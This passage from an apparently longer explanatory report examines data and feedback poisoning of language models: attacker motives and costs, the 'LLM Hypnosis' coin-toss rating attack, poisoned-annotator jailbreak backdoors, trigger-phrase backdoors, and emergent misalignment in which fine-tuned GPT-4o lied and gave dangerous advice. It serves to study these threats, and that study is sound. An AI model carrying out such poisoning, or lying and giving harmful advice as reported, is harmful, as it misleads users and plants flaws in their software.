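They also criticized NewsGuard for not releasing its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting claims as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the separate figure for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers without seeing them. The 5% figure is also weak because the 416 answers came from asking only 13 questions repeatedly, so a slightly different choice of questions could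 have changed the result a lot. The study is explicitly preliminary.

The two explanations can both be true. A propagandist who writes about something nobody else covers is exploiting a data void, and *LLMs grooming or data voids* acknowledges that people can create such voids artificially. Neither test was designed to show whether the articles changed any model's weights, which is the question for learning after deployment. The four chatbots in the smaller study could search the web, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about the data that chatbots retrieve.

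An organization that can publish 3.6 million articles in a year, even mostly copied ones, could probably run accounts that rate a chatbot's answers about a war. Political parties and pressure groups have less money, but they could rely on supporters to rate answers. The 4chan users who gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings may have used real accounts. If thousands of real people rated answers about abortion or immigration according to their politics, a company would struggle to distinguish an organized campaign from honest disagreement.

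### Rivals who want a product to fail

A company might want a model to speak badly of a competitor's product, or want the competitor's own AI assistant to get worse. Both kinds of attack have precedents in other systems. The black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor described the first kind, and two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of something like the second, which Kaspersky denied.

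Microsoft lists "competitor sabotage" among the possible harms of planted recommendations. Its hypothetical example is an invoicing service that gets a model to recommend it, without attacking anyone. Such self-promotion can still hurt competitors, because if a model usually names three products, a company that gets itself onto the list displaces another.

A rival AI developer would have the money and expertise to seriously attempt to sabotage a competitor's model, but it would risk lawsuits and losing its customers' trust. It also might not benefit, because programmers who gave up on a damaged coding assistant could switch to any of several others. Sabotage makes more sense in a market with only two strong products.

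### Criminals who want insecure code or weaker refusals

Some criminals would like a coding assistant to write software with a flaw they know how to exploit. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a hypothetical poisoned model that adds a hidden security flaw to every update of a bank's software. An attacker could plausibly attempt this on a model that learns from use. Cursor, for example, rewards its models when programmers accept or keep the models' edits. An attacker with many accounts could keep edits that contained the flaw and reject those that didn't.

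An attacker could gain a lot, because one insecure pattern in the code the model writes could put the same weakness into software at many companies. But the attacker would have to find out which companies had used the code, and break in before a reviewer or an automated scan caught the flaw. This kind of attack suits a patient, well-funded group, perhaps one working for a government, more than an ordinary fraudster.

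The wish to weaken a model's refusals is a less convincing motive. Criminals who want help with a phishing email gain little from persuading a model to help everybody. They can look for wording that gets past the refusals today, which is evasion, or download a model with public weights and retrain their own copy. Many don't need to do either. *LLMs grooming or data voids* cites reports from Google and OpenAI that malicious users routinely use language models to adapt malware, find vulnerabilities, write phishing messages and translate text.

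### Protesters and pranksters

Some people simply want to damage language models. Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. An AI company's web crawler, the program that collects text for training, follows the links and receives a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. The campaigners declare on their website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, an anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the campaign work for major American AI companies.

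Poison Fountain targets the web text that companies use to train future models, not feedback from a model's users. It is meant to change weights, so it is closer to deployment poisoning than the sellers' buttons are. The number of websites that have joined is unknown, and the companies may be able to filter out the faulty code. TechRadar also considers commercial models hard to poison because companies clean their data first. If the members really work at AI companies, their access to internal systems could be more dangerous than the hidden links.

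The wider movement includes artists who object to companies training on their work. Some of them use Nightshade, a program that subtly alters an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong things. People with this motive could also rate a language model's good answers as bad, and many of them would have genuine accounts.

A Reddit group with 46,000 followers tries to poison AI, both as protest and for entertainment. In June 2026 its members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that, for a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo about this got an AI summary stating that Trump was dead. According to AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo*, the answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report. The citations suggest that the tool was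 summarizing search results and that its model had not learned anything from the posts.

DuckDuckGo has since corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire. A person reading about a bite that gives someone superpowers would probably agree, but DuckDuckGo's tool presented the story as fact.

### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the personality of a young American woman, and took it offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. People often describe Tay as a model that learned from trolls. Its website encouraged this view with the claim that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

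Much of what Tay posted required no learning. It posted many of its worst messages after users told it to "repeat after me" and supplied the words. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay picked it up. Some offensive replies were not repetition. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. But that answer could have come from its original training data or from earlier messages in the same exchange.

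Microsoft's statements don't settle whether the attackers exploited Tay's repeat function or the way it learned. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, which reported that Tay first parroted offensive messages and then generated its own. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability, which could mean either.

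Without clear evidence of poisoning, Tay mainly shows that pranksters will attack a public chatbot within hours if they can see the result. Clear evidence would be a stranger asking Tay an innocent question and getting a reply that only the pranksters' messages could explain, preferably with records of what Microsoft had changed in the model overnight.

Of the cases described here, Tay comes closest to feedback poisoning. None of the others involves false ratings or shows that users changed a deployed model's weights. Such attacks may have happened without becoming public. Operators of spam filters often kept attacks to themselves, and a company that discarded some suspicious ratings would have little reason to announce it.

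### What would an attack cost, and what could it earn?

The attacker's main expense would be accounts. Suppose a free account sells for 10 cents on the black market, so that ten thousand would cost $1,000. If the company learned only from paying customers and charged $20 a month, ten thousand accounts would cost $200,000 for one month, unless the attacker used stolen cards or hijacked accounts. Ten thousand is an arbitrary number, and the actual cost depends on how many poisoned ratings the attack requires.

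Each visit to the pharmacy that the Storm botnet advertised earned about 13 cents in commission, which gives some idea of what a seller could make. At that rate, a manipulated model would have to send the seller 7,700 extra visitors to cover the $1,000. If the attack had a one in ten chance of working, a successful attack would have to bring 77,000 to break even on average. For the paid accounts, those figures are 1.5 million and 15 million. People who ask a chatbot what to buy may well spend more readily than people who open spam, which would lower all four numbers.

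Storm's operators would have had to target about 250 million addresses to get 7,700 visitors. Once poisoned, a popular chatbot could send that many visitors to a shop with no further work by the attacker, because every user gets answers from the same weights. This is the main attraction of poisoning a shared model. It also makes the attack easier to detect, because the company's staff, journalists and competitors can ask the same question and notice the answer.

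The other ways to manipulate an AI answer are hard to compete with:

| What the attacker supplies | Who is affected | When the attacker can see a result |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Anyone whose question leads the chatbot to it | Within a day, in Germain's test |
| A link with a hidden instruction | Each person who clicks it | At once, on the attacker's own account |
| Text for a company to collect for training | Everyone who uses the future model | After the model's release |
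| False ratings or other feedback | Everyone who uses the updated model | After the next update |

How long an attacker must wait for feedback depends on the company. At GPT-4o's pace of roughly one major update every ten weeks, an attacker would have to keep a campaign going for that long, and then couldn't easily tell whether the false ratings had caused a change in the model's answers. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, an attacker could try something in the morning and look for an effect the same day, almost as a spammer tests a disguised message.

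A seller who can get a chatbot to recommend a product by writing an article in 20 minutes has little reason to buy accounts and submit false feedback. Feedback becomes more attractive if chatbots get better at ignoring planted web pages and memory instructions, or if the attacker wants to change something that a web page can't influence, such as how a coding assistant writes a login form. A change in the weights also affects people who never click a strange link, and it doesn't appear in their list of saved memories.

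### Which attackers are likely to come first?

Sellers will probably be the first to attempt feedback poisoning at scale. This is an inference from their behavior elsewhere, since none of the cases above is a confirmed feedback attack by any of these groups. Sellers already manipulate AI answers, they earn money from small changes, and plugin makers package each new trick so that a business without technical staff can use it. Many would consider it marketing. In AdNews, the media researcher Robbie Ford says companies use much the same methods as the poisoning groups and call it optimization.

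Pranksters and protesters could start just as early, since volunteers cost nothing and a campaign needs only a popular post. They would be easier to notice, because a prank needs a visible result to be worth sharing. If most model updates remain weeks apart, many pranksters and protesters will lose interest and go back to manipulating web pages.

States can wait longer for results than commercial manipulators can. They can pay for accounts for months, they don't need sales, and a slight change in how a model describes a conflict might satisfy them. State campaigns could be fewer than commercial ones, but each could last longer and be harder to detect. Criminals who want models to write insecure code are likely to be rarer still, though one success could do more damage than thousands of biased recommendations. They would have most reason to target coding assistants that learn from accepted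 edits, which are also the products that now update fastest.

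## Can ordinary users poison a language model through its feedback buttons?

In laboratory tests, a user who could only send prompts and rate the replies got a small language model to write insecure code and to pick false statements over true ones. The same method rarely got the model to mention an invented fact in an ordinary answer, and the researchers did not try it on a commercial chatbot.

A chatbot's user has less control over the training data than a spammer, who writes the messages that a spam filter trains on. The user writes prompts and rates the model's replies. Preference tuning only makes those replies more or less likely, so anyone who wants to plant a false claim this way must first get the model to produce it.

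### What a rating does to the weights

The effect of a rating is easiest to follow in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of preference tuning that works without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person has picked one reply as better. They adjust the weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

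L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β·log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the reply that the person picked (the winner), and y_l is the other reply (the loser).
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.
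- β is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

We can write r(y) for β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive if the model has become more likely to give reply y than the frozen copy is. The loss falls as r(y_w) rises above r(y_l). To reduce it, each pair changes the weights in proportion to

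β · σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)],

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make reply y more likely. The bracket makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor in front of it shrinks as the model learns the pair.

Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *DPOison-VL*, a study of models that take images as well as text, that the model and the frozen copy are identical at the start of training, so r is 0 for every reply and the factor is β/2 for every pair. The formula therefore gives an unusual reply no extra weight at that point. A user who wants to reward a false reply still benefits from choosing a prompt to which the model gives that reply only some of the time, because such prompts yield the most usable ratings.

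Suppose that the model answers a certain prompt with a false reply with probability *p* and with a true one otherwise. The user asks for two replies and picks the false one. This works only if the two replies differ, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Each such pair pushes the log odds of the false reply, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), upward with a strength of β/2. The average push per attempt is therefore

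2*p*(1 − *p*) × β/2 = β*p*(1 − *p*).

The effect of the feedback is largest when *p*, the probability that the model gives the false reply, is one half. It is then about 25 times as large as when *p* is 1% or 99%. If the model never gives the false reply, the user has nothing to reward, and if it always does, feedback can't make the reply more frequent. The same pattern holds for a thumbs-up on a single reply, where the average push is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

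### Rewarding one side of a coin toss

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; later revised) describes an attack based on this principle. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up only when the model produces the false one. In the simulated training data, the true replies also received a thumbs-down.

Models often followed such requests. Among open models with about 7 billion weights, Qwen 2.5-7B produced the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta did so 68% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced it 43% of the time, but Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the results.

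The main experiments used Zephyr. The training set had 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Zephyr gave a false reply to 68% of the attacker's requests, so a user would need about 300 requests to collect 200 false replies, which one person could do in a day. Most of the tests used a method called KTO instead of DPO. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

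After training, they asked the model about the planted content without any mention of a random choice. Some questions offered two answers, one true and one false, while others were open:

| What the attacker planted | False answer chosen from two | False content in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about fictional entities | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | The model went back to its original answers |
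| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | The model went back to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% comes from a version in which the user ended each request with the question they hoped to influence, such as what the invented animal is. The link between the question and the false answer then carried over better to the question on its own.

A model guessing at random between two options picks the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model went from almost always rejecting the invented animal to performing at chance. That is a large change for 200 ratings, but it did not make the model reliably treat the animal as real. For financial news, the poisoned model chose the false headline clearly more often than chance, though the model already chose it about a third of the time without poisoned training.

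The attack hardly changed scores on a shortened general-knowledge exam, so a company that checked only such scores would not notice it. Such an exam also wouldn't show whether the training had changed the model's behavior on unrelated tasks.

### Why invented facts stayed out of ordinary answers

The attack on facts nearly failed on open questions, which are mostly what people ask a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, and the model still answered as it had before. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, 16% of the open answers contained the false content, but an attacker who could supply half of a company's feedback would have easier ways to do harm.

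Preference tuning can plant a falsehood when the attacker has more control. Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker who could add the plain question and the false reply directly to the training data. With the same 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. An ordinary user can't do this because the model would not give the false reply to the plain question. The user has to elicit that reply with a strange request and then reward it, and what the model learns this way only partly carries over to normal conversation.

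Two-option questions also make the attack look stronger than it is. They test only which of two replies is more likely, but when the question is open, the model can give many other replies. Suppose training raises the probability of a false reply from one in a million to one in 10,000 and lowers that of the true reply from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The false reply is then ten times as likely as the true one, but the model still says something else almost every time.

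Insecure code avoids this problem, which may be why it appeared in 60% of open answers. The flaw Hillel and colleagues chose was a single setting that turns off the check of a website's security certificate. A program that fetches data from a website either turns the check off or leaves it on, so even the open task comes close to a choice between two options. The model had also seen such code before, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than overruling what it knows. This is the study's most encouraging result for criminals who want a coding assistant to write insecure code.

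The attack was far weaker with DPO. Using the same prompts and 10% poisoned pairs, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers, though it's unclear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the rise above the original model. The 11% is far below the 51% and 65% they got with KTO, which suggests that the training method matters a great deal. They instead describe the effects as comparable to those of KTO and conclude that the vulnerability isn't specific to one method.

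Another recent test of DPO found a similar gap between what a model learned and what appeared in its replies. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied attackers who offer developers a poisoned dataset that also raises their models' test scores. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they trained two models with DPO on a public preference dataset in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the winning reply included an unprompted negative opinion of AI, and the losing reply gave similar information without it.

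| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned reply more likely than the other, training pairs, before | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative opinion of AI in replies to new prompts, before | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference on nearly all the training pairs but expressed it in only a minority of new replies. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO trains a model to make the winning reply more likely relative to the losing one, which doesn't necessarily make the winner likely. That fits the example above, but their test can't confirm it, because the first two rows compare existing replies to training prompts and the last two measure free writing on new prompts. The models may also have had trouble applying the preference to new prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

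The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study wrote both replies in every poisoned pair, which is much more control than a chatbot's user has. If such an attacker gets the behavior in only 7% or 30% of replies, a user who can only rate replies would probably do worse under the same training. But not all companies use DPO, and few say exactly how they turn clicks into changes to the weights.

None of this shows how well the attack would work on ChatGPT or a similar product. Hillel and colleagues trained open models that are small by current standards, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. A company could discard ratings on prompts that ask the model to choose at random. Users' clicks are also only part of the data OpenAI and Meta train on.

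### Corrupt annotators

Before researchers worried about feedback buttons, they studied the people companies hire to compare replies. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The annotator wants to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any request containing the word, while it still refuses harmful requests without it.

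They simulated this on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and then tuned the language model against it on the same prompts.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer reply from 73% to 42.5% when the secret word was present. Without the word, the model was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

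The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in it only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. If all annotators did the same amount of work, one in 20 would have to take part. A backdoor limited to a single topic, murder, worked with 3% poisoned.

The second stage offers some protection because the language model now writes the replies instead of the annotator choosing them. The corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful reply only if the language model happens to produce one. This is the low-*p* problem from the formula above, which Hillel and colleagues get around by asking for a random choice. Rando and Tramèr also thought the training might tolerate some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

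Their setup favored the attacker in some ways. It had no checks for suspicious labels, and it reused the annotators' prompts in the second stage, so the language model trained on prompts containing the secret word. They warned that bad labels could become harder to control if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users. A company can interview its annotators, compare their answers and dismiss the ones who cheat, but it knows much less about someone who clicks thumbs-down on a free account.

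### Does the attacker need a number of examples or a share of them?

A popular chatbot collects far more ratings than the 2,000 in Hillel and colleagues' main test. If an attacker must supply 10% of the ratings, attacking a service with 10 million ratings would take a million false ones. If 200 false ratings are enough regardless of how many honest ones there are, one person could carry out the attack.

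The damage from poisoning a filter like SpamBayes depends on the attacker's share of the training set. The dictionary attack used 101 messages against a training set of 10,000. Against a set of a million, it would have needed about 10,000 messages to do the same damage.

Language models appear to differ, at least for some attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

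The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 in the models they attacked with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

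They found much the same in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model do so more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

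Hillel and colleagues saw something similar with ratings. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about false financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, because each one pushes the model the same way while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions. This is the best evidence that a small number of ratings could be enough to poison a model. But the study tested only one kind of content, using two-option questions, and its largest clean set was tiny compared with what a big chatbot collects.

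Souly and colleagues didn't test ratings, so their result doesn't fill that gap. Their attacker wrote the text the model learned to produce, whether gibberish, German or a harmful answer, while a user with feedback buttons has to get the model to write it first. Their training also directly made the attacker's text more likely. A rating may instead affect the model through a reward model, or count only in comparison with another reply.

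Their triggers were also phrases that don't occur in normal text, so the clean data contained no examples that would train the response away. But if an attacker plants a false claim about a well-known company, honest users will ask about the company too, and some will reward the true answer or mark the false one as wrong. These ratings work against the attacker's, and their number grows with the service. Few ratings would oppose a false claim about a subject that hardly anyone asks about, as with the rare words in phone keyboards.

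Even where a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, they have to reach the training data. If a company trains on one in 100 of the ratings it collects, an attacker must submit 25,000 to expect 250 to be used. The number needed also depends on the training settings. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, increasing the size of each weight adjustment lowered it from 90 to 20.

In their earlier study, Rando and Tramèr thought the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. They trained a language model twice on data with 3% poison, so it saw as many poisoned prompts as in a single pass through data with 6%. The backdoor worked, but less well than after one pass with 5%. This is weak evidence against the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because seeing the same example twice probably teaches a model less than seeing two different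 ones. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they also didn't vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples constant. Rando helped lead both studies, so the change of emphasis reflects new evidence more than a dispute between rival groups.

### When the feedback is what people do

Some systems learn from users' behavior instead of feedback buttons, and an attacker can fake that too. The 2026 paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes a hypothetical travel assistant that learns which flight providers its users prefer. Manipulated feedback gradually shifts its recommendations toward the attacker's choice. The example shows how the attack would work, but not how much false feedback it would take.

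For a coding assistant, we can make a rough estimate from the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one. Suppose that Tab could make either of two suggestions at the same point in a program, one safe and one with a hidden flaw. Honest programmers accept the safe suggestion with probability *q* and the flawed one with probability *f*. Attackers, who are a share *a* of the people who see the suggestions, accept every flawed one and reject every safe one. The average rewards are

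flawed: *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − 0.25

safe: (1 − *a*)*q* − 0.25.

The flawed suggestion gets more reward if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*)(*q* − *f*). If honest programmers accept the safe suggestion 40% of the time and the flawed one 10%, because they usually notice the flaw, attackers need to be about 23% of the people who see the two suggestions. Reaching that share would be very expensive for a common task but might be feasible for a rarely used software library.

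If honest programmers don't notice the flaw, *q* and *f* are equal and their choices cancel out. The flawed suggestion's acceptance rate is then higher by exactly *a*, however small the attackers' share is. A tiny advantage could still be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in what people accept. With a share of 1% and an acceptance rate of 40%, each suggestion would need roughly 20,000 views before the difference clearly exceeded chance. A service with hundreds of millions of requests a day could reach that number quickly for common tasks, but the attackers would then have to supply 1% of a much larger volume of feedback.

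This calculation treats each situation separately, but a real model applies what it learns in one place to similar code elsewhere, which could help either the attackers or the honest majority. It also assumes that the attackers can get the model to offer the flawed suggestion often enough to reward it. Still, it shows why hidden flaws suit this kind of attack better than false facts do. Many users would object if a chatbot told them about an animal that doesn't exist, but a programmer may accept a line of code that works and never find out that it is unsafe.

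## Why can one bad update change more in a language model than in a filter?

If an attacker trained a coding assistant to write insecure code, its answers on other subjects might also become harmful. In several experiments, models trained on code with hidden flaws began to give harmful answers to questions about money, medicine and politics. Poisoning a word-counting spam filter has no such side effect, because training on one word hardly changes the scores of the others.

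### Why errors in SpamBayes stay local

SpamBayes keeps separate counts for each word. Suppose it has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and "watch" and "invoice" have each appeared in 20 messages of each kind, giving both words a raw score of 0.5. If it then trains on one more spam message that contains "watch" but not "invoice", the score of "watch" rises to 0.512, while the score of "invoice" falls to 0.49995, only because the total number of spam messages has increased by one. Because the filter scores words separately, Nelson and colleagues had to fill their dictionary attack with every word whose score they wanted to raise.

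The range of possible damage is also small. However badly someone poisons SpamBayes, it can only label a message as ham, spam or unsure.

### How training on one example changes the answer to another

A neural network has no separate entry for each word. The same weights contribute to many different responses, so an adjustment made for one example can affect others. For a small training step, a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let L_a be the loss on example *a*, and let ∇L_a be its gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes as each weight changes. A step of size η on example *a* changes the weights by −η∇L_a. The loss on another example *b* then changes by approximately

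ΔL_b ≈ −η (∇L_a · ∇L_b).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on *a* also makes the model more likely to give the reply in *b*. If it is zero, the likelihood of that reply doesn't change, and if it is negative, the reply becomes less likely.

A model with only two weights shows the difference between separate and shared features. Let its tendency to give a harmful reply be

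s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 for requests about code and x₂ is 1 for requests about money, and otherwise they are 0. Both weights start at 0. The gradient of s is the list (x₁, x₂), so a step of size 0.1 toward a harmful reply adds 0.1 to the weight of each feature present. A code request has the features (1, 0) and a money question has (0, 1), so the inner product is 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. Training on the code request raises w₁ to 0.1, leaves w₂ at 0 and has no effect on the money question.

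Now let x₂ stand for something both requests share, such as a person relying on the model for help. The code request becomes (1, 1), the money question is still (0, 1), and their inner product is 1. The same step raises both weights to 0.1, so s rises by 0.2 for the code request and by half as much, 0.1, for the money question, even though the training included nothing about money.

In SpamBayes the features are words, so two messages affect each other only through words they share. A language model learns its own features during training, and a single feature may respond to both code and advice. Two examples can therefore have similar gradients without looking alike. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) found that as training went on, the examples with gradients most similar to a given example's mostly shared its label, even when the connection could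 not be seen from the distance between the inputs.

The formula is only an approximation, because real training takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this kind of approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often fit when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the pattern of inner products between examples stayed almost the same throughout fine-tuning. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work often assumed the approximation was close without measuring it.

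Many modern spam filters also use neural networks, so the formula applies to them too. Poisoned mail could change how such a filter classifies messages that share no words with that mail. A language model therefore differs from these filters in degree. It handles far more subjects, and a bad update can cause it to give dangerous advice or make a false claim, while a filter can only misfile a message.

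### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model only on insecure code could make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. The training data was 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that after this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

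Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the request is harmless, the model can learn to give insecure code without assuming malice. SpamBayes has no counterpart to this, because a word adds the same amount to the counts whatever else is in the message.

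The size of the effect depended heavily on the test questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. One of the eight was "How do I make a quick buck?" *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the strongest effects of the models in that study.

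### What the model might be learning

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the shared feature inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found 2.1 million. They selected 1,000 that became more active after training on bad advice, then artificially strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten had the most control over misalignment.

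They called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training. They think fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, and those characters also behave badly on other subjects. The toxic persona would be the second feature in the two-weight example.

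Studies of other models give some support for this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on bad answers strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened those for refusal and empathy, though most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any misalignment training, which makes it less likely that this part is just a by-product of that training.

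In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told a model to play an evil character instead, distance made no difference. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

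This fits the gradient formula, which also predicts that an update will affect related requests more than unrelated ones. It doesn't rule out persona features, because a feature could be partly shared between subjects. But Li and colleagues provide good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply replace the model's character with an evil one, although their scores came from another language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with a human's.

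*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was the better match 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. The gradients came from models that were already misaligned, so the result shows that insecure code and harmful answers are connected after the training, but not how strong the connection was beforehand.

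### Reward alone can cause it

Most of these experiments trained models to copy bad answers that someone else had written, which chatbot users can't do. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, where the model wrote its own answers and an automatic grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Harmful behavior also spread beyond the training subject here, especially in a version of the model without safety training. This setup is closer to how a product like Cursor's Composer learns, from rewards for its own output. But the grader rewarded bad answers consistently, while an attacker would supply only some of the rewards.

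Wang and colleagues found that the damage from training on insecure code was easy to reverse. They trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behavior remained after 180 steps.

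The speed of recovery may depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice recovered after about 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

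### How many models does it affect?

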